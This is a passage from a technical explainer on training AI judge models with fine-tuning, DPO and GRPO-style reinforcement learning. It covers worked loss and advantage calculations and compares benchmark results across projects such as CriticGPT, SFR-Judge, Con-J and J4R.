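After four rounds, the judge's score on one benchmark, VL-RewardBench, had risen from 0.383 to 0.538, about level with a model eight times its size. Its score on the hallucination section (descriptions of things that are not in the image) rose from 0.304 to 0.514. That section tests much the same skill as the altered captions. On a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, the overall score rose only from 0.499 to 0.539, and the safety score barely moved, from 0.317 to 0.329. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety improved so little because the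 training data contained no deliberately harmful answers. They also used scores on these benchmarks to decide when to stop training, and the VL-RewardBench score had dropped to 0.488 in the third round, so the final score may be somewhat inflated.

In one comparison, the researchers replaced the most common answer with the true answer from the dataset. Surprisingly, the resulting judge did about 9% worse on the two relevant sections. This was partly because more of the majority-vote pairs survived the filter, and the gap narrowed when the researchers matched the amount of data. They suggest that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning in the judgement, but this is equally true of pairs chosen by majority vote, so the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

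### When the worse answer is not worse

An altered instruction can be so close to the original that the same answer works for both. Zeng and colleagues expected this and removed such pairs by hand. Wang and colleagues relied on their prompt, which asks for an answer that doesn't suit the original question, and on a later filtering step.

In one of their published training examples, a user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers divide the difference of 4,200 by 12,000 and get 35%, but Answer A calls this the percentage difference and Answer B calls it the percentage increase. In the judgement, both answers get full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, but A gets four out of five for understanding the context and B gets three. The stated reason for preferring A is that "percentage difference" is the more specific term. If anything,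 B's wording is more exact, since dividing by the earlier value gives an increase. A fair verdict would have been a tie, which the format does not allow.

The filter can't be expected to catch many of these cases. If the judge gives the reference verdict with probability *p* each time, and the samples are independent, at least one of 15 judgements will match it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

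A judge that guesses has a *p* of 0.5, so practically every pair is kept. If the answer labelled worse is actually better, and the judge recognises this nine times out of ten, *p* is 0.1 and the pair is still kept 79% of the time. The training data then includes one of the judge's rare mistakes. Requiring a correct verdict with the answers in both orders, as Lin and colleagues do, makes lucky matches less common.

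Random order keeps such pairs from teaching the judge to favour A or B. The mistaken labels may also be scattered enough to cancel out, like the random errors in the previous section. But imitating the percentage judgement still teaches a judge to invent distinctions.

### Built-in and natural mistakes

A judge trained on answers with deliberately inserted flaws may learn to spot how the flaws were made. In the work of Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 altered instructions in a consistent way, often just replacing a phrase with a related one. In Self-Taught Evaluators, one model wrote all the worse answers from the same prompt, which included the better answer. If this produced a habit of style, a judge could use it to tell the two answers apart in every pair without reading the question.

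Judges seem to learn less from more obvious flaws. When Wang and colleagues asked a model directly for bad answers, the judge reached 80.7% on RewardBench after one round, about three points lower than with altered instructions. Frick and colleagues raise the same concern about benchmarks and prefer pairs of real model answers with real errors, because these are what a reward model encounters in training.

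The reasoning scores in the table are consistent with this concern. In RewardBench's reasoning section, both answers address the same question. Training on altered instructions raised the reasoning score to 83.9% by the third round, but it fell to 81.0% by the fifth. A single round of training on pairs of right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems gave 83.0%.

The natural remedy is to mix sources, and later projects at Meta combined altered-instruction pairs with mathematics pairs whose answers could be checked. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used this mix for preference training. Whitehouse and colleagues reused the data for reinforcement learning, with 17,000 altered-instruction pairs and 5,000 mathematics pairs.

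Xu and colleagues used a much larger set of 2.5 million examples. They argue that Self-Taught Evaluators drew on too few questions and a single source of answers, and that its method could not produce data for other tasks, such as finding the wrong step in a solution. Their collection combines existing human and model labels, inserted errors, and answers graded against known solutions. For each item, the judge writes four judgements, and the researchers keep one correct judgement for fine-tuning. They then continue training the updated judge on new items.

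Xu and colleagues' 20-billion-parameter judge scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, where every pair contains a natural mistake by GPT-4o. The 70-billion-parameter J1 judge, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 60.0%. This difference is weak evidence about the two training methods, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the model Xu and colleagues started from, already scored 59.4%. Their training added about five points on JudgeBench and less than three on the correctness half of PPE.

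It raised scores more on narrower tasks. The score for locating errors in mathematical solutions rose from 73.9 to 84.4, and accuracy on a test of when a model should call a tool rose from 61.3% to 76.7%. The training data included pairs from the same source as the tool-calling test. As with Chat Hard, the largest gains came where the training data resembled the test.

### What imitation leaves out

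A correct verdict can also come with bad reasons. In one example from Lin and colleagues, one of two answers miscopied a long number from an image. The judge chose the other answer, but praised its description of the font and never mentioned the wrong digits. The filter kept this judgement because it checks only the verdict. The reasons may still improve over the rounds. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, Lin and colleagues found the reasoning from later rounds better in 55% of cases and worse in 10%.

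Imitation also wastes much of what the judge writes. In the train example, the four discarded judgements would have shown which mistakes this judge tends to make. The filter also drops every pair on which all the judgements were wrong, so the judge gets no training on the cases it finds hardest. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) addresses both problems. It tells the model which answer is better and has it write a judgement to match. This supplies a correct example even for hard pairs, but the model may make up reasons to fit the verdict. The paper also keeps the wrong judgements and uses DPO to train on right and wrong ones together.

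## Preference learning and direct preference optimisation for judges

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs, so it can use the wrong judgements that supervised fine-tuning discards. For evaluators, the term covers both preferences between answers, which train a reward model, and preferences between judgements, which train a judge. Preferences between judgements raise the meta-evaluator problem again, because somebody or something has to decide which judgement is better.

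### Preferences between answers

Classic reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the first section, a reward model gave the two answers to the train question 2.1 and −1.4. The difference is 3.5, so the model predicts that a person will prefer Answer A with probability 0.97. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the person actually made. This loss is 0.03 if the person chose A and 3.5 if they chose B.

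The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question leaves all the predictions unchanged. So if an answer to one question scores 2.1 and an answer to another scores 1.5, that doesn't show that the first answer is better. This property also makes it possible to do without a separate reward model, as explained below.

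### CriticGPT and preferences between critiques

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied this kind of reward model to critiques in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a programming question and an answer, quotes parts of the code, and comments on what is wrong with them. Most of the training data came from the following procedure.

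1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. The researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the inserted bug, whether it invents problems, and how good it is overall.
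3. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall ranking.
4. The critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring critiques more likely.

The reward model here is a learned meta-evaluator. Consistent with premise 4, it also needed training, which came from people. The chain can stop at the contractors because they know where the bug is and the critic doesn't.

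When two contractors compared the same critiques of ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more often when the code had an inserted bug and they could see its description. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of unaltered code, and these did far worse. The researchers suspect that the contractors' disagreement produced a worse reward model. The size of the gap in the critics' performance is less certain than their main results because they measured it with GPT-4 instead of human raters.

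Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases involving bugs that reviewers had previously found in real ChatGPT answers. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human critics did. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT's performance on inserted bugs.

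McAleese and colleagues also found that limits in the reward model's data affected CriticGPT, which learned to leave out types of error that contractors had rarely inserted. It still invented bugs more often than people did. An early version did not significantly help contractors choose between a working and a failing solution to a hard competition problem. Contractors had also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did. People's preference for a critique is evidence that they found it useful, but when they cannot check a critique, it is easier to make it seem useful than to make it correct.

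### How direct preference optimisation works

Training CriticGPT required a reward model as well as a critic. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, does not require a separate reward model.

The method starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage of training. For any reward r, the policy that strikes the best balance is

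π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes output y given input x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. The number β controls how closely the policy has to stay to the reference, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

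Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible output, which is impractical. But it is the same for any two outputs for the same input, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. The remaining terms are probabilities that the two models can compute. For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]),

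averaged over all the pairs, where π_θ is the model in training.

For a judge, the input x contains the instructions, the question, and the answers to be judged. The outputs y_w and y_l are two complete judgements, each with a rationale and a verdict. The log probability of a judgement is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Each log ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one judgement compared with the reference model.

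Suppose that the preferred judgement of the train question ends in A and the rejected one ends in B. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −38, so at first the judge is more likely to write the bad one. With β = 0.1, the loss looks like this at three possible points:

| State of the judge | Log-probability of preferred | Log-probability of rejected | Log ratios | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
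| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 and 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred more likely, rejected less | −36 | −44 | +4 and −6 | 0.313 |
| Both less likely | −42 | −50 | −2 and −12 | 0.313 |

In the second row, the log ratios differ by 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.313. DPO weights each pair's update by how badly the judge still ranks the pair. This pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so it now has less influence on further training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make a model's output degenerate.

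The third row has the same loss, although the preferred judgement has become less likely than it was before training, because DPO only requires the gap to widen. This is a drawback when developers want the judge to write the preferred judgement, and the three DPO projects described next all add some SFT loss, which directly raises that judgement's probability.

### SFR-Judge

In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang and colleagues at Salesforce trained a family of judges called SFR-Judge. Their teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote 20 judgements per item. They sorted these judgements using reference verdicts from 17 datasets with human labels and five with model labels.

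The 680,000 training pairs are of three kinds:

- **Full judgements (70%).** Both judgements have a rationale, and the preferred one reaches the reference verdict.
- **Bare verdicts (15%).** These are the same pairs with the rationales removed, so the judge learns to prefer "A" to "B". In a full judgement, only a few tokens settle the verdict, and the rest can dilute the training signal.
- **Reconstructed answers (15%).** The judge reads a correct judgement and has to write the answers that it was about. The real answers count as preferred, and a guess by a smaller model counts as rejected. The aim is to teach the judge what kinds of answers deserve particular judgements.

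Wang and colleagues trained judges called SFR-Judge, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. On seven, the judge compares two answers; on four, it gives a rating; and on two, it decides whether an answer meets a requirement. The largest judge averaged 84.3% on the pairwise benchmarks, compared with 82.3% for a judge from the Self-Taught Evaluators project and 76.8% for GPT-4o. For six of the seven, these figures use whichever order of the two answers gave the better result, which inflates the scores of judges with position bias. SFR-Judge had less position bias than most judges, and its 8-billion-parameter version kept its choice 89.0% of the time when the answers were swapped, compared with 71.9% for the model it started from.

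Part of the lead comes from tests that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues trained on data from Prometheus, an earlier judge project, and two of the benchmarks are test sets from the same project. Without the pairwise Prometheus test, the lead over the Self-Taught Evaluators judge shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.2. On ratings, the largest SFR-Judge had an average correlation of 0.76 with the reference scores, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o leads by 0.74 to 0.73 without the Prometheus ratings test. GPT-4 produced four of the six sets of reference scores, so a high correlation partly reflects agreement with another model.

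In a further experiment on the effect of β, the researchers continued training the 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 pairs of answers that were supposed to stick to a supplied document. At β = 0.01, the lowest value tried, accuracy on a benchmark of such tasks reached 55.6%, with little loss on the general pairwise benchmarks. Higher values kept the judge closer to its general-purpose starting point, and it specialised less. An ordinary Llama model given the same training reached only 45.2%, so the judge's earlier broad training on judgements helped it with a new kind of judging task.

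### Judgements from the judge itself or from a teacher

Con-J, the judge in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, is trained without a teacher model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the model that becomes the judge, writes eight judgements of each item, and the researchers use human labels to sort them into right and wrong. When all eight reach the same verdict, they provide no pair of right and wrong judgements. The researchers therefore also give the model hints about which answer is better, as the previous section described. They use a true hint to get the preferred judgement and a false hint to get the rejected one. This produces a pair for any item, but the rejected judgement may not contain a mistake that the model would make without the false hint.

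The project also trained classic reward models from the same base model on the same human labels. This makes it possible to compare the two kinds of preference learning directly:

| Training of Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on correct judgements | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| DPO with hints (Con-J) | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
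| Classic pointwise reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

(Figures are percentages of pairs in which the evaluator picked the answer that people preferred.)

Con-J was three points better than the reward model on text creation and about level on the other two. Its rationales seem to help most when the labels are biased. In one experiment, the researchers rewrote some of the mathematics training data so that the right answers were always wordier, or always more conversational, and then tested on pairs with the opposite pattern. Con-J held up better than the reward model. Once the pattern affected more than about a third of the data for wordiness, or a fifth for style, it also held up better than a version of itself trained to give only verdicts. This is a reason for caution about training on verdicts alone, which SFR-Judge avoids by mixing them with full judgements.

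Con-J's verdicts were not always based on its rationales. GPT-4o scored judgements from five stages of Con-J's training, and later rationales were more accurate but less consistent with the verdicts. In one example, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line and have built 350 metres a day for three days. One answer correctly says they must build 475 metres on each of the two remaining days, and the other says 700 because of a subtraction error. Con-J's rationale called both answers correct and praised the wrong one slightly more, but its verdict was for the right one.

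*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds its pairs differently, taking the preferred judgement from a stronger teacher judge and the rejected one from the judge in training or a weaker model. It also varies features that should not matter, such as the order, length and format of the answers, so that the judge learns to ignore them. Which judgement counts as better depends partly on which model wrote it, so if the teacher is wrong about an item and the rejected judgement is right, DPO pushes the judge towards the mistake.

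The judge may also learn to copy the teacher's style, since style is often the easiest way to tell a strong model's writing from a weak one's. While developing SFR-Judge, Wang and colleagues took preferred judgements from the 70-billion-parameter teacher and compared two sources of rejected ones. The resulting judge averaged 77.6% on pairwise tests when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected judgements, and 78.8% when the teacher wrote them. Using the teacher for both also made the judge more consistent, as it kept its choice 85.9% of the time when the order of the responses was swapped, up from 80.7%. Judges seem to learn more from pairs in which the good and bad judgements are otherwise alike.

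### SFT compared with DPO

Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of their training contributed to the 8-billion-parameter judge:

| Training | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Classification accuracy (%) | Rating correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, no bare verdicts | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, no reconstructed answers | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
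| SFT and DPO, all three kinds of pair | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

SFT produced most of the improvement in ratings but only 1.9 of the 9.6 points gained on pairwise tests. Removing the pairs that contained only verdicts, with no reasoning, lowered the score by 4.6 points. This was a larger drop than removing the reconstructed answers caused, even though the judge still wrote a rationale during the tests. So a large part of the gain depended on the verdict-only pairs.

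SFT did even less for Con-J, adding between 0.8 and 1.8 points in the three domains, while the full method added 8.4 to 21.6. The Con-J researchers offer a plausible explanation. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so Answer 2 is better" is a correct judgement of some items, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for others. A model that imitates both learns mainly their shared wording. DPO pairs a right and a wrong judgement of the same item, so the model learns mostly from the difference in which answer they choose.

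Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, found a similar pattern with much less data. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on GPT-4o judgements that were correct in both answer orders. For DPO, they used items that GPT-4o had judged wrongly or inconsistently. They sampled six judgements of each item from the fine-tuned judge and sorted them by whether they matched the reference verdict. The judge scored 87.7% on RewardBench after SFT and 92.7% after both stages. Applying DPO directly to the developer's chat version of the model raised its score from 87.0% to 91.8%.

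This judge was trained on about 40,000 examples in total and matched the RewardBench score of the largest SFR-Judge, which was trained on 680,000 pairs. The comparison between SFT and DPO is less controlled than in the other two projects because the DPO stage used harder items. RewardBench was also the only test in this comparison. Some of the training data came from PRM800K, which is also the source of RewardBench's mathematics items, though Yu and colleagues checked that no test items were included.

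In FairJudge, SFT appears to matter more than DPO. Yang and colleagues trained the judge with SFT, then DPO, then a form of reinforcement learning, and measured the effect of removing each stage. On a test with human labels, the full method had an F1 score of 72.2, with equal weight given to verdicts of A, B and tie. The score was 68.7 without SFT, 70.1 without DPO and 69.5 without reinforcement learning. But the judge trained without DPO still learned from its mistakes, because reinforcement learning rewarded right verdicts. The result therefore doesn't contradict the other projects, which compared DPO with imitation alone. SFT is useful for teaching the format and the criteria, and contrast between right and wrong judgements seems to account for most of the improvement in a pairwise judge's accuracy.

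### Who decides which judgement is better

DPO removes the reward model, but it still needs pairs of judgements with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The meta-evaluator is whatever ranks each pair. In SFR-Judge and Con-J, a program ranks judgements by comparing their verdicts with labels, so the judge depends on known verdicts, as in SFT. *JURIST* ranks them by testing the candidate programs. *JURIST* also tried KTO and ORPO, two other preference-learning methods, on the same task. Without its special weighting of the training data, the resulting judges differed from the DPO judge by at most two of 131 problems. The choice of loss made little difference there, but whether the contractors knew the bug made a large difference for CriticGPT.

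Wrong labels may do more harm in DPO than in SFT. If the reference verdict is wrong, SFT teaches the judge to imitate a mistaken judgement, while DPO also makes the correct judgement less likely. DPO also gives the most weight to pairs that the judge ranks against their labels, so if the judge learns from other items to rank a mislabelled pair correctly, that pair gets more weight in training.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* describes reinforcement learning on verdicts as the dominant method today. This method samples new judgements during training but relies on the same kind of labels, which don't show which of two judgements is better when both reach the same verdict.

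Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, use DPO to train judges on their rationales as well as their verdicts. They collect eight judgements of each item, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. A judgement with the right verdict always ranks above one with the wrong verdict. When all eight verdicts are right, they pair the judgements with the best and worst rationales, provided the gap in quality is large enough. About 3,000 of their 8,000 pairs are of this kind. Compared with training on verdicts alone, the method raised the JudgeBench score of a Qwen3-8B judge from 48.3% to 52.0%, and that of a Llama-3.1-8B judge from 39.1% to 42.6%. Some of the gain may come from having more usable pairs, since a method that compares only verdicts gets no pairs from items on which every verdict is right.

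To score the rationales, Sun and colleagues split each one into separate claims. One model checks whether the claims are supported and follow from one another, and another lists the important differences between the answers, which a good rationale should mention. The training data contains human preferences between answers but not between rationales, so these models determine which of two correct judgements is better.

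## Reinforcement learning with a reward for the right verdict

Reinforcement learning relies on the same reference verdicts as SFT and DPO, so any advantage must come from how it uses them. The main difference is that it works online, so the judge keeps learning from its own new judgements.

### How a judging task gets a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics because a program can compare a model's final answer with an answer key. A request for a poem has no answer key, but if developers have two poems, A and B, and a reference verdict that A is better, a program can check a model's answer to the question "which poem is better?"

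Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 this way on their 22,000 altered-instruction and mathematics pairs, with a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. The reward depends only on the verdict, but training also makes reasoning that leads to right verdicts more likely. The trained judges often list criteria, write their own reference answer, and recheck the answers before choosing.

A judge that guesses between two options is rewarded half the time, whereas a model that guesses at a mathematics problem almost never is. Each lucky reward reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. These effects mostly cancel out over many judgements, but they make the training signal noisier.

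### How GRPO uses the rewards

Most of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO, the algorithm that trained CriticGPT, needs an extra network that predicts how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the judge write a group of judgements of the same pair and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. Each judgement then gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

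Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where Rᵢ is the reward of judgement i.

Suppose the judge writes eight judgements of the train question and six of them end in A, the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right judgement gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. Other results give other advantages:

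| Right judgements out of 8 | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

The rarer result in a group gets the larger advantage, positive or negative. Training therefore strongly reinforces a single right verdict on a hard pair and strongly discourages a single mistake on an easy one. If all eight verdicts are the same, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

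The algorithm then adjusts the probability of every token in a judgement according to that judgement's advantage. If r is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, GRPO maximises the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right judgement earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, which prevents one lucky group from changing the judge too much.

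*JURIST*, the project that trains judges of computer programs, calculates how much a judge can learn from a pair of programs. If the judge is right with probability p, the strength of the signal is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the judge is right half the time. The researchers had three untrained models judge each training problem eight times. On easy problems, the eight judgements were either all right or all wrong 38% of the time for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 64% for the one with 4 billion and 70% for the one with 8 billion. A stronger judge therefore learns less from the same data, and developers need harder pairs as their judges improve.

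### Rewarding the right verdict in both orders

A judge that always picks the first answer earns an average reward of 0.5, the same as one that guesses. To counter this, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch. In a stricter version, they gave a reward of 1 only if the judge picked the better answer in both orders. Under that rule, always picking the first answer earns nothing, and guessing earns 0.25 on average.

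These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on the correctness half of PPE:

| Training | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in neither order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 22.4 |
| Both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 21.5 |
| Both orders, stricter reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 27.3 |

(The first and last columns follow from the published accuracies for each order.)

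The stricter reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by almost five points, but it raised the share judged wrongly in both by even more. The judge became more consistent without becoming more accurate. The result was somewhat better on JudgeBench, where the share judged correctly in both orders rose by 3.4 points and the share judged wrongly in both rose by only one. Consistency is still useful, for example because it makes a ranking less arbitrary. But users can see that the judge is unsure when its verdict changes with the order, and they lose that warning when it makes the same mistake in both orders.

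*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes GRPO itself. The judge writes 32 judgements of each pair, 16 in each order. The algorithm computes two advantages for each judgement, one relative to the 16 in the same order and one relative to all 32, and adds them.

The effect is clearest for a judge that always picks the first answer. All 16 of its judgements are right when the better answer comes first, and all 16 are wrong when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO would treat the two orders as separate groups. Rewards don't vary within either group, so the judge would not learn to correct its preference for the first answer. When all 32 judgements are grouped together, the mean reward is 0.5, so the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

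Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, in several ways on 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to logic and mathematics questions. They also built ReasoningJudgeBench, a test of 1,483 pairs made the same way as JudgeBench.

| Training | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, same choice in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
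| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 |
| SFT | 42.9 | 62.9 | 33.0 |
| DPO | 46.6 | 68.3 | 38.8 |
| GRPO | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 |
| GRPO, each order a separate item, double training time | 51.7 | 77.7 | 42.0 |
| J4R | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 |

J4R clearly beats ordinary GRPO here, but again most of the gain is in consistency. If a judge changes its choice when the two responses are swapped, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so average accuracy can be calculated from these figures. Average accuracy rose from 64.7% before training to 66.3% with J4R on JudgeBench, and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. These gains are about one and a half points, while the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by seven to eight points.

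### A pointwise judge trained only from pairs

A pointwise judge avoids the order problem, but its training seems to need a correct score for every answer, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to give one answer 7.4 out of 10. Whitehouse and colleagues avoided the need for correct scores by having the judge score each answer in a pair without seeing the other. Both judgements earn 1 if the better answer got the higher score. In the train example, scores of 8.2 for Answer A and 3.0 for Answer B earn the reward, and so would 4.1 and 4.0. With 6.0 and 6.5, both judgements earn nothing, even if the assessment of Answer A was sensible.

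The small pointwise judge was right on 53.8% of PPE correctness pairs. The best pairwise version of the same size scored 43.9%, but it had to be right with the two responses shown in both orders. Guessing would score 25% under that rule, while random pointwise scores without ties would be right 50% of the time, so the comparison favours the pointwise judge. The pointwise version of the same model already scored 42.9% before training.

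Much of what the pointwise judge learned was to give fewer tied scores. On JudgeBench, ties fell from 26.9% of pairs to 8.0%, and correct rankings rose from 46.3% to 57.7%. Accuracy among the pairs with different scores stayed at about 63%. The judge may still have learned something about quality, because those pairs now include ones it used to tie, which are presumably harder. Overall, it gained about six correct rankings for every ten ties it eliminated, only slightly more than the five expected from random guessing.

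### Penalties, formats and finer scores

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts. It made almost no difference to scores on PPE or RewardBench, but the JudgeBench score rose by 2.9 points and the FollowBenchEval score fell by 6.3. FollowBenchEval is a set of 205 pairs that test whether answers obey several constraints at once.

Probably none of these changes is a real effect, because the advantage formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any shift or change of scale. Rewards of 1 and −1 therefore produce exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0. *JURIST* gives 1 for a right choice and 0.5 for a wrong one, which is also equivalent. The values matter only if there is a third outcome, such as an output with no readable verdict. If such outputs were rare in J1, the differences mostly reflect variation between training runs,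 and a gap of three or four points on a small benchmark is weak evidence.

A reward for correct formatting did not help J1 either. But in *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), removing the format penalty lowered the RewardBench score of a Qwen2.5-32B judge from 90.5% to 79.4%. This may be because a Think-J judge has to state both which answer it prefers and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 3, so it has more ways to get the format wrong.

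Some projects reward more than the right verdict. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to score two answers from 1 to 10, using GPT-4's scores as the reference. A well-formatted output earns 1 point. Ranking the answers in the right order adds 2, and the wrong order subtracts 1.5. Matching both reference scores exactly adds another 1. If the match isn't exact but the order is right and the total error is at most two points, the judge gets 0.6 instead. A judge with the right order also gets 0.2 if its scores are at least as far apart as the reference scores.

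Suppose that the reference scores are 8 and 5:

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The bonus for a wide gap could encourage exaggeration, but exaggerated scores earn a smaller closeness reward. Huang and colleagues tested a reward based on the gap alone, without reference scores, and their judges tended to give extreme scores. The RewardBench score of a Qwen2.5-7B judge was 82.0% with this reward and 85.3% without it.

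The finer rewards seem to help JudgeLRM. On PandaLM, a test with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter judge had an F1 score of 75.1. Removing the closeness and gap rewards lowered the score to 70.4, and adding a bonus for longer reasoning also lowered it, to 71.3. The same model trained with SFT on the same dataset scored 68.0. On a test labelled by GPT-4, as the training data was, reinforcement learning led SFT by less than two points, so its advantage was larger on the human labels.

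But the advantage did not extend to hard reasoning. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested JudgeLRM-7B on JudgeBench, it judged 33.7% of pairs correctly in both orders. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Chen and colleagues had started from, scored 38.9% without any further training. JudgeLRM often broke the output format, which explains some of the shortfall. Its training data may explain more, because the data relied on GPT-4's scores, which are a poor guide to answers that GPT-4 cannot easily check.

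### Judges that run code

Reasoning in text is a poor way to check some things, such as how often a letter appears. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TIR-Judge, a judge that can write short Python programs, run them and read the results before it decides. In one example, a user asks for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge's program counts 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, but also detects lower-case text in the second, so the judge picks the first. Qwen3-8B, working without code, counts 23 and 20, concludes that both answers fail, and then picks the second because it supposedly has more.

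The reward here is a product:

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V).

C is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the output has the right format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A right verdict after a failed program therefore earns only 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing, even if the code is good. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, V is 1 only if the judge also uses no code, because a program is unlikely to help there.

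Before reinforcement learning, letting Qwen3-8B run code barely changed its score on PPE correctness, from 65.5% to 65.7%. After training on 26,000 examples, it scored 75.7%. The gains were largest where a program can check the answer, at 22 points on instructions with checkable constraints, 14 on mathematics and 11 on programming. They were only three points on general knowledge and one on graduate-level science. Xu, Chen and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data without code execution. It did worse than the judge that could run code on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly better on chat and safety.

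Code gives the judge evidence other than its own opinion, both during and after training. This resembles the point about premise 4, that a checker can be reliable because it has better information, except that here the judge has to decide what to check.

### DPO compared with online reinforcement learning

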